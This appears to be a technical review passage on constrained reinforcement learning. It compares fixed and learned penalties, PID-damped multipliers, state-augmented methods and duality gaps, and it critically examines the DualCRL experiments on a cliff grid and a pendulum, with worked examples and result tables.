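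Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty brings the probability of every unsafe action below any chosen level, as long as the agent can still avoid failure from its current state. The probabilities of the other actions come as close as desired to those in the solution of the constrained problem. If the deployed agent always takes the most likely action in each state, a finite penalty makes it completely safe. The proof assumes that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state.

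The necessary penalty also depends on how long after the decisive action it is applied. A car on ice may be certain to crash 20 steps before it does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty applied at the crash counts for only 12% of its size when the driver makes the choice that causes it. The minimum penalty therefore grows exponentially with the longest such delay. Penalising the loss of control instead of the crash would lower this minimum.

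Raising the temperature can also make the agent safer. Massiani and colleagues first show this on a small grid with three cliff cells. In one version, a fence removes the actions that lead into the cliff, so the agent has only three actions next to it. The entropy there is at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, compared with ln 4, or 1.39, in cells with four actions. As the temperature rises, the agent's most likely route moves away from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal. Without the fence, a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty, and the policy becomes less safe.

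They then trained agents on two control tasks. In the first, a pendulum starts upright and earns the most for leaning at 40°, an angle its motor is too weak to hold. Falling past 90° incurs a penalty of 90. In the second, a one-legged robot hops forward in the MuJoCo physics simulator and incurs a penalty for falling over. Training had no noise. In the tests, the program took the most likely action and added a random disturbance at every step. The table shows the share of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each. The noise figures are the largest possible disturbance. The pendulum's actions range from −2 to 2 and the robot's from −1 to 1.

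| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20% | 92% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

Raising the temperature to gain this robustness lowered returns in tests without noise. The pendulum stood closer to upright, and the hopper moved with smaller, slower hops. At high temperatures some hoppers learned to stand still, which is safe and earns the reward for staying upright but doesn't do the task. The last row suggests that too high a temperature can reduce both reward and safety, although the hopper results varied widely between training runs.

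The experiments don't fully separate the effects of temperature and penalty. Each task kept the same stated penalty at every temperature, but a failure also ended the episode, so the agent lost the entropy bonus it could have earned afterwards. Massiani and colleagues note that this loss acts as an extra penalty that scales with the temperature.

De Cooman and Suykens advise against lowering the temperature during training if robustness matters, but they lower it in their own tests. Their final policies may therefore stay closer to danger than a policy trained at a constant temperature would.

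### Charging only for the excess

A fixed penalty can also handle a limit that allows some use, if it charges only for the part of the cost above the limit. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, subtract a fixed weight β times the square of the excess, measured on the policy's average behaviour. In the two-state chain, the average reward is (10/9)d(R), so with the limit d(R) ≤ 0.5 the agent would maximise

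(10/9)d(R) − β max(0, d(R) − 0.5)²

For β = 10 the best d(R) is 0.556, and for β = 100 it is 0.506. The agent randomises roughly as the designer wanted, but always slightly exceeds the limit. Penalising the excess without squaring it would remove the overshoot once β is above the multiplier, which is 10/9 here. Wolf and colleagues prefer the squared penalty because it has no kink at the limit.

To train the agent, the program converts this penalty into a per-step penalty in R, equal to 2β times the current excess. The per-step penalty therefore changes during training even though β is fixed. At the optimum it is 10/9, the same value that a learned penalty would reach. Unlike a multiplier, it depends only on the policy's current behaviour and doesn't accumulate past violations.

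Wolf and colleagues apply the method to exploration. Their agent has no task reward and tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible by maximising the entropy of the visitation density p(s,a). The effect of a limit is therefore measured by how much it reduces this coverage.

In one experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the agent moves a point around a plane and has to stay close to a reference policy that always heads for the centre. The constraint limits the KL divergence between the two policies' visitation densities to 2, 20 or 200 nats. They tested the policies from 30 starting positions. Under the strictest limit the agent stayed mostly near the centre, and under looser limits it visited the plane more evenly. They present the results as maps of visits, without a single score, so the experiment shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

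It would be hard to choose these limits in advance. A divergence of 20 nats means that the agent's visits are typically e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as dense as the reference policy's in the same places. Coverage still improved between limits of 20 and 200 nats, even though 20 seems to leave the agent completely free. This is probably because the estimated density of the reference policy is extremely small away from the centre.

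A similar experiment on a small grid used the Euclidean distance between the two densities, with limits of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. These limits are easier to interpret because the distance cannot exceed about 1.41. Again, a looser limit gave the agent a higher entropy.

### Fixed or learned penalties

The main practical argument for a fixed penalty is that a learned one can swing back and forth, as in the two-state chain. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that learned penalties were sensitive to the multiplier's step size. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best multiplier for a fixed policy jumps between extremes even when the cost is known exactly.

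Wolf and colleagues compared their squared penalty with a learned penalty on two tasks. On a grid with four holes, each step in a hole had a cost of 50 and every other step had a cost of −0.001. The average cost per step had to be at most zero, which allows about one step in 50,000 to be in a hole. In the other task, a cart had to swing up a pole without moving more than 2 units from the centre. The table shows how many of the policies saved late in training met each task's condition, over ten runs on the grid and five with the cart.

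| Condition | Squared penalty | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: cost within 0.1 of the limit | 97% | 65% |
| Grid: cost within 0.01 of the limit | 92% | 51% |
| Cart: cost within 0.1 of the limit | 97% | 70% |
| Cart: cost within 0.01 of the limit | 94% | 53% |
| Cart: pole up for more than 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

The learned penalty kept swinging around the limit, so whether the final policy complied depended partly on when training stopped. Wolf and colleagues had tuned its step sizes and momentum on the grid, so careless settings alone don't explain the poor result there. But they tested only one method with a learned penalty, and their own method adjusts its penalty as the policy changes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the plain fixed penalty used on the cliff grid would do as well as their method.

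Overestimating β did little harm. On the grid, raising it from 0.005 to 100 increased the training time from 2,200 to 10,000 epochs but left the final coverage almost unchanged. With the cart, weights from 10 to 200 gave similar results. If longer training is acceptable, a designer could therefore start with a large weight. Massiani and colleagues warn, though, that a very high penalty can cause numerical problems when a neural network estimates the values.

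The weight still depends on the units of the cost. When Wolf and colleagues reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed larger weights and tested values 25 times as high as before. The change also loosened the limit to about one hole per 2,000 steps, because fewer ordinary steps were now enough to offset each hole.

Augmented Lagrangian methods combine a squared penalty with a learned one. The learned multiplier can remove the overshoot that the squared penalty leaves. But *CSPO* (2026) warns that a single parameter usually controls both the squared penalty and the multiplier's growth. In deep reinforcement learning, this can make the multiplier grow too fast and oscillate, so the designer often has to tune the parameter for each task.

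Learned penalties are useful for limits that the designer may want to revise, because their final size estimates how much task reward relaxing the limit would recover. If the multiplier on an unstable cell settles near 2, each permitted visit would save about two steps, and the designer can decide whether the cell is worth repairing. A fixed weight of 3,000 would keep the agent out of the cell just as reliably, but the designer couldn't tell from it whether the detour adds two steps or two thousand. Learned penalties are less informative for transition constraints, where any sufficiently large multiplier is optimal and only the smallest of them measures the recoverable reward.

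## Training an agent under the limits

Most of the penalties so far came from solving a linear program, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. Without them, an agent has to find the penalties from experience while it learns the task. De Cooman and Suykens's algorithm, DualCRL, does this with the same training loop for every kind of limit in their framework.

### The training loop

The agent first acts for a while and stores each step (state, action, task reward and next state) in a replay buffer. It keeps adding steps as it trains, and the program repeats this loop:

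```
draw a random batch of steps from the buffer
update the critic, which estimates q(s,a)
update the policy
update the estimate of the visitation density
update the penalties
```

Each update takes a small step that lowers a loss. The critic's loss is the average of (q(s,a) − y)², with the target

y = r(s,a) + r̃(s,a,s') + γ × (average of q(s',a') over the policy's choices of a')

Here r̃ is the total change that the current penalties make to the reward. The square makes overestimates and underestimates count equally. The buffer stores only the task reward, and the program adds r̃ when it samples a step, so the current penalties apply even to old steps.

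The policy's loss is minus the average of q(s,a) over actions drawn from the current policy, so that lowering the loss raises the value. If the designer also uses KL regularisation, the loss gains the term α log[π(a|s)/π_T(a|s)], which penalises departures from the trusted policy.

The density model's loss is minus the average of log d(s) over the states in the batch. Training lowers this loss by assigning more density to the states that occur most often. The densities must add up to 1, so other states get less.

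In the last loss, each penalty is multiplied by a factor that depends on the limit.

| Limit | Penalty or bonus | Factor in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget constraint | λ | limit − cost, both as averages per step |
| Upper bound on visits | r_U(s,a) | p_U(s,a)/p(s,a) − 1 |
| Lower bound on visits | r_L(s,a) | 1 − p_L(s,a)/p(s,a) |
| Upper bound on an action's probability | r_U(s,a) | d(s)π_U(a\|s)/p(s,a) − 1 |
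| Lower bound on an action's probability | r_L(s,a) | 1 − d(s)π_L(a\|s)/p(s,a) |
| Average transition constraint | r_C(s,a) | −c(s,a,s') |

The factor is the slope of the loss with respect to the penalty. For the first five rows, it is negative when the policy breaks the limit, so a gradient descent step raises the penalty. When there is slack, the factor is positive and the step lowers the penalty.

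### One update of a penalty

Suppose the policy takes an action with probability 0.9 and the cap is 0.7. Since p(s,a) = d(s)π(a|s), the density d(s) cancels and the factor is

0.7/0.9 − 1 = −0.22

With a step size of 0.01, a batch containing only this state-action pair would raise r_U by 0.0022. If the probability later drops to 0.6, the factor becomes +0.17 and the penalty starts to fall.

The factor applies only when the agent takes the action, which it does on 90% of its visits to the state. Averaged over all visits, the slope is 0.9 × (−0.22) ≈ −0.2, which is the cap minus the actual probability. Dividing by p(s,a) therefore keeps frequent actions from having too much influence just because they appear more often in the data.

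For lower bounds, the division can make the updates noisy. If an action has a floor of 0.3 and a probability of 0.01, the factor is −29, but it appears only once in a hundred visits. If the probability is zero, the agent never takes the action, so the action's bonus never grows, even though this is the worst violation of the floor. A program that imposes floors must therefore make sure the agent explores those actions.

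Penalties in rarely visited states also grow slowly. In a state where the agent spends all its time, an excess of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01 raise the penalty by 0.002 per update, so the penalty takes 500 updates to reach 1. If the agent spends 1% of its time there, it takes 50,000 updates. Strict limits on the agent's behaviour in rare emergencies reduce average reward only slightly, but the agent takes longest to learn them.

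Penalties must not become negative, since a negative penalty would reward the agent for moving closer to a limit. When the penalties are stored in a table, the program sets any negative entry to zero after each update. When a neural network produces them, its last layer can apply the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. However, softplus is nearly flat where its output is close to zero, so small penalties grow slowly. If a single adjustable number x sets the penalty and the program takes plain gradient steps, a penalty of 0.01 rises about 10,000 times more slowly than a large one. The agent could therefore break a limit for a long time after conditions change.

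### Estimating densities from old data

With few states, the program can estimate d(s) by counting visits. For continuous states, De Cooman and Suykens suggest three methods. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each recently visited state and adds them up, which works when the state has few dimensions. A Gaussian mixture fits a limited number of normal distributions to the data. A normalizing flow learns an invertible map from a simple distribution to the distribution of visits.

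Any smoothing can blur the edge of a restricted region. If the agent often stops one kernel width short of the edge, a normal kernel places 16% of the density from each of those visits inside the region. The program may then penalise the agent for visiting a region it never enters.

A larger problem is that the buffer contains steps from earlier policies, whereas the derivations assume data from the current one. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 steps, the agent has been spending 5% of its time in a state, and the limit is 1%. If the agent stops visiting that state, the estimate falls to 1% only after 8,000 new steps. Until then the penalty keeps rising, although the agent already complies. De Cooman and Suykens recommend updating the density model faster than the policy, but this doesn't remove old steps from the batch. For the kernel estimates in their pendulum test, they excluded old steps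 by using only recent states.

Old data are less of a problem for action density bounds. If the program takes π(a|s) from the current policy, the factor π_U(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1 has the right sign regardless of which policy produced the step. The age of the data then affects how fast the penalty changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

Drawing steps uniformly from the buffer also ignores discounting. On the shortest route across the cliff grid, the start cell is one of the 13 steps, or 7.7%, but its visitation density with γ = 0.9 is 10%. To estimate the discounted density, the program has to weight each visit at step t by γᵗ, as Qin and colleagues do.

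### Why penalties swing

In the example with a 70% cap on the better action, both actions have the same changed reward when the penalty is at its ideal value of 1. The critic then rates every mix of the two actions equally, so its ratings don't move the policy towards the 70/30 mix. Only changes in the penalty can return the policy to that mix, and they come late.

If the penalty is x, the first action is better than the second by 1 − x. Suppose that in each round the program adds 0.1 × (1 − x) to the first action's probability, and then adds 0.1 × (the new probability − 0.7) to x. If the probability starts at 0.9 and the penalty at 1, the probability swings between about 0.5 and 0.9 and the penalty between about 0.8 and 1.2. Each cycle takes about 63 rounds, and the swings never die down. Whenever the probability returns to 0.7, the penalty is furthest from 1, so the probability moves past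 the limit again.

An entropy bonus helps because it breaks the tie. With a temperature of α = 0.1, each penalty has a single best mix, which is 70/30 at a penalty of about 0.915. If the penalty is 0.1 too high, the best probability for the first action drops from 70% to 46%. At α = 0.01, the same error reduces it to about 0.01%. Lowering the temperature during training, as De Cooman and Suykens do in their tests, can therefore bring the swings back late in training.

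A value-based learner has no explicit policy and takes whichever action currently has the highest value. In this example, it always takes the first action when the penalty is below 1 and the second when the penalty is above 1. Its average over many rounds may be close to 70%, but at the end of training it takes the same action every time.

### Recognising what has gone wrong

A designer who plots each penalty alongside the violation of its limit can tell the common failures apart.

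| What the plots show | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The violation shrinks, but slowly, as the penalty rises | Penalty steps are too small, or visits are rare | Larger steps |
| Both swing, with the penalty a quarter of a cycle behind | Penalty steps are too large for the critic and policy to follow | Smaller steps or damping |
| The violation levels off while the penalty rises steadily | No policy can meet the limits | Check the limits and loosen one |
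| The policy flips between actions while the penalty stays near one value | A value-based learner faces an optimum that is a mix | An explicit random policy |
| The agent complies, but the penalty on visits keeps rising | The density estimate includes old data | Estimate from recent steps |
| The penalty on a transition rises although the agent avoids it in tests | Exploration still samples the transition | Cap the penalty |

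De Cooman and Suykens describe the trade-off behind the first two rows. Changing the penalties in small steps leaves the agent violating the limits for many rounds, but large steps can overshoot before the value estimates reflect the new penalties. In their tests, they updated the penalties only once for every ten critic updates.

Training under infeasible limits can also look successful. If a state has only two actions, each with a cap of 0.4, their probabilities must sum to 1 and so exceed the caps by 0.2 in total. The sum of the two penalties therefore rises at a constant rate. Once each penalty reaches 50, together they lower the changed reward of both actions by 10. The agent will then avoid the state if it can. The penalties stop growing and the plots look fine, but the designer has unintentionally closed off the state.

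Unlike the factors for the other limits, the factor for a transition constraint, −c, doesn't shrink as the agent complies. Every sampled transition with a positive cost raises the penalty, however rare the transition has become. If an action always has a cost of 1, makes up 1% of the samples, and the step size is 0.01, its penalty rises by 10 every 100,000 updates. This doesn't change the optimum, because any sufficiently large penalty is optimal. But if the learned policy itself must keep a 1% chance of taking the action, a penalty of 300 lowers the value of the state by 3, and the agent may start to avoid the state too.

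### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a controller whose job is to hold the cost at its limit. The usual rule adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A lag of a quarter of a cycle is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. They add a proportional term and a derivative term:

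λ = K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_P × (current excess) + K_D × (latest change in the excess)

The program still keeps λ at or above zero. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the agent exceeds the limit and removes that increase as soon as the excess is gone. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. Both terms are zero at a steady solution exactly on the limit, so they don't change the solution training should reach.

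In the 70% example, a proportional term with K_P = 1 shrinks the swings by about 5% per round, to about 4% of their original size after 63 rounds. Stooke and colleagues explain the general reason by describing training with the equation of an oscillator. The curvature of the objective and the constraint acts as friction, and the proportional term adds friction in the direction that changes the cost. The 70% example has no curvature, so its only friction comes from the proportional term.

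The derivative term is riskier because, according to Stooke and colleagues, it may be prone to instability. They leave a rigorous analysis of the new terms, including how to choose the three coefficients, to later work.

In one test by Stooke and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot had to press buttons within a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training under the usual rule, but with PID control the oscillations died down and the robot kept to the limit. They report that their method achieved the best results at the time on the Safety Gym benchmark.

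*Saute RL* (2022) found no such advantage in its tests. Even after considerable tuning, PID control did not perform significantly differently from an ordinary learned penalty, and neither method converged on the Reacher task. PID control seems worth trying when the plots show the quarter-cycle lag, but the evidence doesn't suggest it will help on every task.

*CSPO*, published in 2026, adds a correction to the multiplier only while the agent is over the limit. To first order, the shortest change to the policy's parameters that removes an excess g has length g/‖∇g‖, where ∇g is the gradient of the excess with respect to the parameters. The correction is therefore a coefficient times g/‖∇g‖². With an excess of 2 and a coefficient of 1, a gradient of length 4 puts the policy 0.5 away from the limit and gives a correction of 0.125. If the gradient has length 0.5, the policy is 4 away and the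 correction is 8.

The correction is zero within the limit, so the method keeps the same candidate solutions (the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum), though training isn't guaranteed to find the best of them. The paper reports faster recovery from violations and higher returns within the limits than earlier learned-penalty and fixed-penalty methods. Its convergence analysis also caps the multiplier at a fixed maximum. In DualCRL, such a cap would stop the growth caused by exploration.

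### Adding the multiplier or the budget to the state

A program can also use the swings instead of damping them. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds the multiplier λ to the state, so the agent learns what to do at each value of λ. The program keeps updating λ while the trained agent is running.

Suppose the agent faces the 70% choice repeatedly, and the limit applies to its average behaviour. The agent takes the first action when λ is at most 1 and the second when λ is above 1. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.03 after the first action and falls by 0.07 after the second, so λ can stay near 1 only if the agent takes the first action 70% of the time. The agent doesn't have to choose at random, and training doesn't have to find a single policy that produces the mix.

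The paper proves that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy, even in problems where no weighting of the rewards leads to that policy. However, someone has to keep measuring the cost after deployment to update λ. The method also meets the limit only over time, which isn't enough if the designer wants a 70% cap on every choice.

*Saute RL* instead adds the remaining budget to the state, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. An agent that exceeds the budget receives a very large penalty, infinite in theory. The method is meant to keep the cost of every run within the budget, not just the average cost. The table shows safety costs during training on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal.

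| Method | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| Ordinary learned penalty | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID control | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Learned penalty on the worst cases | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| *Saute RL* | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The last two methods do better at the upper quantiles partly because the others don't try to limit the worst runs. Still, the low average shows how much adding the budget to the state can help. The infinite penalty is awkward to analyse, so *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces it with a bounded one. It adjusts the reward at each step by the change in a smooth function of the running balance. These changes largely cancel over a run, so the paper can bound both the lost reward and the violation.

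*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) combines the accumulated cost with a learned multiplier. In the main version of the method, UCP, the constraint applies only to the part of each run's cost that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 25, an agent whose costs are 0 in half its runs and 50 in the other half satisfies an ordinary budget constraint, but its average excess is 12.5. UCP would raise the multiplier until the excess was close to zero.

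UCP also avoids using old data in its multiplier updates, because it periodically runs new episodes with the current policy to measure the excess. The designer can change the budget after training, since the policy takes it as an input. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that UCP matched or beat existing methods on all six velocity tasks they tried in Safety Gymnasium, and beat them on all sixteen navigation tasks. In one navigation task, a version that limited only the average cost averaged just under the budget but often exceeded it in single episodes, sometimes by more than a factor of two. Limiting the excess lowered the return slightly.

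### Training without a learned multiplier

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a fixed weight η but lets the penalty take effect gradually before the agent reaches the limit. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is ηx above the limit and ηα(exp(x/α) − 1) below it, where α here sets how gradually the penalty takes effect. The slope is η at the limit and falls towards zero well inside it, so the agent has a reason to keep some distance from the limit but little reason to move much further away. Hazra and colleagues report that the method balances return and safety better than existing methods on benchmark tasks.

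Hazra and colleagues also state that if η is at least as large as the ideal multiplier, the resulting policy solves the original constrained problem. The two-state chain with the limit d(R) ≤ 0.5 is a counterexample. Its ideal multiplier is 10/9, but with η = 20/9 and α = 0.1, the penalised objective is highest at d(R) = 0.431, and the average reward falls from 0.556 to 0.479. The agent stays too far inside the limit because the penalty is already steep enough there to outweigh the reward. A second theorem of theirs allows for an error that grows with η and α, and it describes this example better.

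Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use no weight. Their method computes one direction for changing the policy that would raise the reward and another that would lower the risk of future violations. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines what is left.

For example, let the reward direction be (1, 0) and the risk direction (−0.6, 0.8). After the correction, they become (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 0.8). Scaling each to length 1 and adding them gives (0.8, 1.6), which has a positive component along both original directions. Hao and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and small enough steps, every such update raises the reward and lowers the risk. A real program estimates its gradients from samples, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

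In an emergency-braking test, Hao and colleagues' method stayed safe from every starting state tested and came within 1.05% of the best possible result on average. The methods they compared it with were further from the best result or violated the constraints. But their method minimises risk, which suits a limit of zero violations better than a budget that the designer wants the agent to use. All the methods in this section can break limits early in training, which a mask would prevent.

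### The duality gap

Training with penalties relies on the value program and the density program having the same optimum. The difference between their optima is called the duality gap. Linear programs have no gap as long as some policy meets the limits. This covers every problem with finitely many states and actions in which the policy can be any rule, because a mixture of two policies' visitation densities is always the density of some third policy. Paternain and colleagues reported a more general result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019).

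The gap can appear when the program can't represent every policy. The value-based learner is an extreme case. In the two-state chain with d(R) ≤ 0.5, the best deterministic policy within the limit stays in L and earns nothing. The value program's optimum is still 5/9, which only a random policy can earn, so there is a gap of 5/9 that no multiplier can remove.

Neural networks can create a gap even if the policy is random, because they share parameters between states. Suppose the agent makes two choices in a row, and the network gives the same output in both states, so the agent moves right with the same probability θ each time. Moving right twice gives a reward of 1, and moving right the first time has a cost of 1. The expected cost is θ, and the expected reward is θ². If the expected cost may be at most 0.5, the best policy is θ = 0.5, with an expected reward of 0.25.

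With a penalty of 1, the agent maximises θ² − θ, which is zero at θ = 0 and θ = 1 and lowest at θ = 0.5, so training moves the policy away from the correct answer, towards always or never moving right. The optimum with penalties is 0.5, so the gap is 0.25. A network that can distinguish the two states can move right half the time at first and always after that, which earns 0.5 and closes the gap.

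A more flexible network can reduce the gap, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient steps will find the best policy. De Cooman and Suykens do not analyse the errors that neural networks introduce into DualCRL, and leave this to future work. They suggest that models convex in their parameters, such as kernel methods, would not introduce a gap.

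## Testing the limits on small environments

De Cooman and Suykens tested DualCRL on the cliff grid and on a pendulum. They chose small environments partly because, with so few dimensions, they could draw the policy, its visits and the adjusted values, and see what each constraint had done. The simple rewards also lead to well-known behaviour, so any change is easy to recognise.

They ran two experiments on the grid and one on the pendulum, and found the settings by trial.

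| Setting | Cliff grid | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Learned models | Tables | Neural networks |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Warm-up steps | 640 | 1,000 |
| Replay buffer | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| Batch size | 32 | 64 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Step size for the critic | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Step size for the penalties | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Temperature α, start to end | 1 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 0.001 |

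### Unstable cells and ridges

In the first experiment, two cells near the cliff are unstable, and two ridges make sideways moves difficult. De Cooman and Suykens limited the visitation density of each unstable cell to a small positive number ε. On the ridges, they gave a positive transition cost to every choice of "left" or "right". They used the value-based version of DualCRL.

After 20,000 steps, the agent went around both the unstable cells and the ridges. A second picture shows the adjusted values after 50,000 steps. In it, the penalty on an unstable cell also lowers the value of moving towards that cell from its neighbours. The penalty on a ridge lowers only the value of sideways moves, and the agent can still move up and down there.

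A picture is better evidence on this grid than in most environments because every move succeeds. If the policy is deterministic, a reader can follow the arrows from the start to the goal, count the steps and check every limit. But the policy and the values come from different moments in training. Learned penalties can fluctuate, so a policy that complied after 20,000 steps may not have complied after 50,000. The picture of visits shows the program's own estimate of the density, so an error in it could hide a violation.

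The effect of ε also depends on how density is calculated. With γ = 0.99, a cell that the agent enters once per run has a density of at most 0.01 if we count the time after the agent reaches the goal. If the program instead counts steps in the buffer, one cell on the shortest route accounts for 1/13 (7.7%) of them. An ε of 0.02 would have no effect under the first convention, but under the second it would allow the agent to enter the cell in fewer than a third of its runs. De Cooman and Suykens say only that ε is small, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose both a value and a convention.

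The ridges are an easy test for a transition constraint because every move succeeds. The mean cost of an action is therefore just its cost, and the averaging in the constraint has no effect. De Cooman and Suykens acknowledge that bounds on p(s,a) could have given a similar result here. A mask on "left" and "right" would also have given a similar result.

### A cautious teacher against a lower bound

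The second experiment gives the agent two conflicting requirements. KL regularisation pulls the agent towards a trusted policy, the teacher, which moves as far from the cliff as possible. Action density bounds require the agent to choose "down" with a probability above 0.5 in every cell of the top row except the first and last. The temperature α, which sets the strength of the KL regularisation, falls exponentially during training.

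De Cooman and Suykens report that the agent still copies the teacher after 4,000 steps. By 8,000 steps, the bounds have begun to push it out of the top row, and it explores more of the grid. After 50,000 steps, it has found a shorter route close to the cliff. They present this as an example of how α controls the balance between the teacher and the other aims.

The contribution of the bounds is less clear. The best route without any bounds runs along the edge and never enters the top row. Even in the top row, "down" and "right" lead to equally short routes, so choosing "down" half the time adds no steps. The bounds conflict only with the teacher, whose influence fades anyway.

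In a rough calculation where the teacher gives each move it disfavours a probability of 1%, each such move adds a penalty of α log 100, or about 4.6α. The edge route has 11 of these moves, so its total penalty is about 51α. It is four steps shorter than the top row, so it becomes worthwhile once α is below about 0.08. If α falls at a constant percentage rate from 1 to 0.01, it passes that level a little after the middle of training. By the end, the total penalty is only about 0.5, and the agent would prefer the edge route with or without the bounds.

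The bounds may still have helped the agent leave the top row sooner, but checking this would require runs with the same teacher and no bounds, which De Cooman and Suykens don't report.

### The pendulum

In the third experiment, the agent applies a torque to a pendulum to swing it up and hold it upright. The reward penalises distance from the upright position and, less heavily, speed and torque. De Cooman and Suykens added two constraints. The first keeps the visitation density at or below ε everywhere in the upper right quadrant, so that the pendulum swings up on the left. The second is a budget constraint on the squared angular speed.

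The experiment used the actor-critic version of DualCRL, which learns an explicit random policy, and estimated densities from the last 5,000 states. It compared ten trained models with a baseline that had the same entropy bonus but no constraints. Each model ran for four episodes of 200 steps, and the results are two maps of visits, one with the constraints and one without.

With the constraints, the pendulum swung up on the left and avoided the highest speeds. It used the lower right quadrant to gain momentum and entered the upper right quadrant when balancing near the top. Some of the remaining visits to the closed quadrant came from episodes that started there. If all starting angles are equally likely, about 10 of the 40 test episodes started there. By the flow equation, the quadrant's total density is then at least a quarter of 1 − γ, or 0.0025, whatever the agent does.

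The maps show that the agent changed sides. But swinging up on the left mirrors swinging up on the right, so the limit doesn't reduce the reward for most starting positions. Both constraints were applied together, and without runs with only one, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Combining ten models in one map can hide a failure. If nine models obeyed the limit and one always swung up on the right, the map would show visits on the right at a tenth of the density that ten such models would produce. This tenfold difference is 2.3 on the map's natural logarithmic colour scale. A reader could easily mistake the failing model's visits for the unavoidable ones from random starts.

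### What the three experiments leave untested

The experiments show that one training loop can handle several kinds of constraint, alone or in combination, and produce sensible behaviour. But De Cooman and Suykens tested their two new kinds, action density bounds and transition constraints, only on the grid. They give no tables of returns or violation rates, and their only comparison is with the unconstrained pendulum.

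None of the experiments checks whether the agent can hold an action's probability at a bound that reduces its reward, as in the 70/30 example. Learned penalties tend to oscillate in such cases. This is the largest omission, and it is easy to miss in the pictures.

De Cooman and Suykens published the work in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025 and released their code. The code's instructions are reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Dual Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an entry in an index of open-source software. According to the instructions, the code reproduces all the paper's experiments, and the only jobs listed are "cliffwalk" and "pendulum", so the published version doesn't seem to have added a third environment. The code accepts any combination of the constraints and has a mode for analysing trained models, so other researchers could run it with more seeds and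 calculate the missing rates.

### A study that reports probabilities

A newer study, *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026), reports numerical results on a small grid. It trains two controllers together, a regular one to finish the task at low cost and an emergency one to keep the agent within a set of safe states.

The emergency controller's objective is a survival rate Λ. Under a fixed policy, the probability of staying safe for n steps shrinks roughly in proportion to Λⁿ. With Λ = 0.99, the agent has about a 55% chance of staying safe for 60 steps, and with Λ = 1 the probability doesn't shrink. The emergency controller maximizes Λ against the worst actions the regular controller could take, so its protection doesn't depend on how the regular controller behaves.

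Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's value estimates converge. If some emergency policy can keep the agent safe whatever the regular controller does, the policy that training approaches in the limit also keeps it safe. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration during training or policies from finite training runs, so the experiments still matter.

The first experiment uses a five-by-five grid with three unsafe cells between the start and the goal. The shortest safe route takes eight steps. The regular controller picks a direction, and the emergency controller picks one of two modes, Normal or Shield. In Normal mode, the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In Shield mode, the probability falls to 0.6, but the agent stays where it is whenever a move would take it into an unsafe cell.

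The second experiment uses CarGoal, a driving task from Safety Gymnasium, with a fixed layout. A row of hazards separates the car from its goal, and the car can drive around either end. Lin and colleagues reduced the simulator to 169 safe states and one unsafe state by allowing only certain positions, four headings and two speeds.

They trained each method with 100 random seeds, for 150,000 steps on the grid and 300,000 on CarGoal. To evaluate a policy, they switched off exploration and used the transition probabilities to calculate its chances of reaching the goal and of entering an unsafe state within 60 decisions. The results therefore contain no sampling error from test episodes. Their method had a violation probability of exactly zero in both environments. RCRL and RESPO, two earlier methods also designed to keep every state safe, reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

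These results are more informative than a map of visits, but the zero is not very impressive, because an agent that always used Shield would never enter an unsafe cell, even if it had learned nothing else. Next to an unsafe cell on the grid, the worst regular action has a 70% chance of entering it in Normal mode and no chance in Shield mode, so the emergency controller's choice is easy. Away from the unsafe cells, the two modes are equally safe, and the emergency controller has no incentive to choose the faster one. A comparison with an agent that always uses Shield would have shown how much the training added.

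The earlier methods had the same two modes and still failed, which counts in favour of the new one, but they maximise discounted objectives, whereas the new method minimises an average cost. The theory also does not cover CarGoal, because it assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other under every policy. The evaluation covers only policies without exploration, so its count of zero violations does not include training.

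### A grid with a known answer

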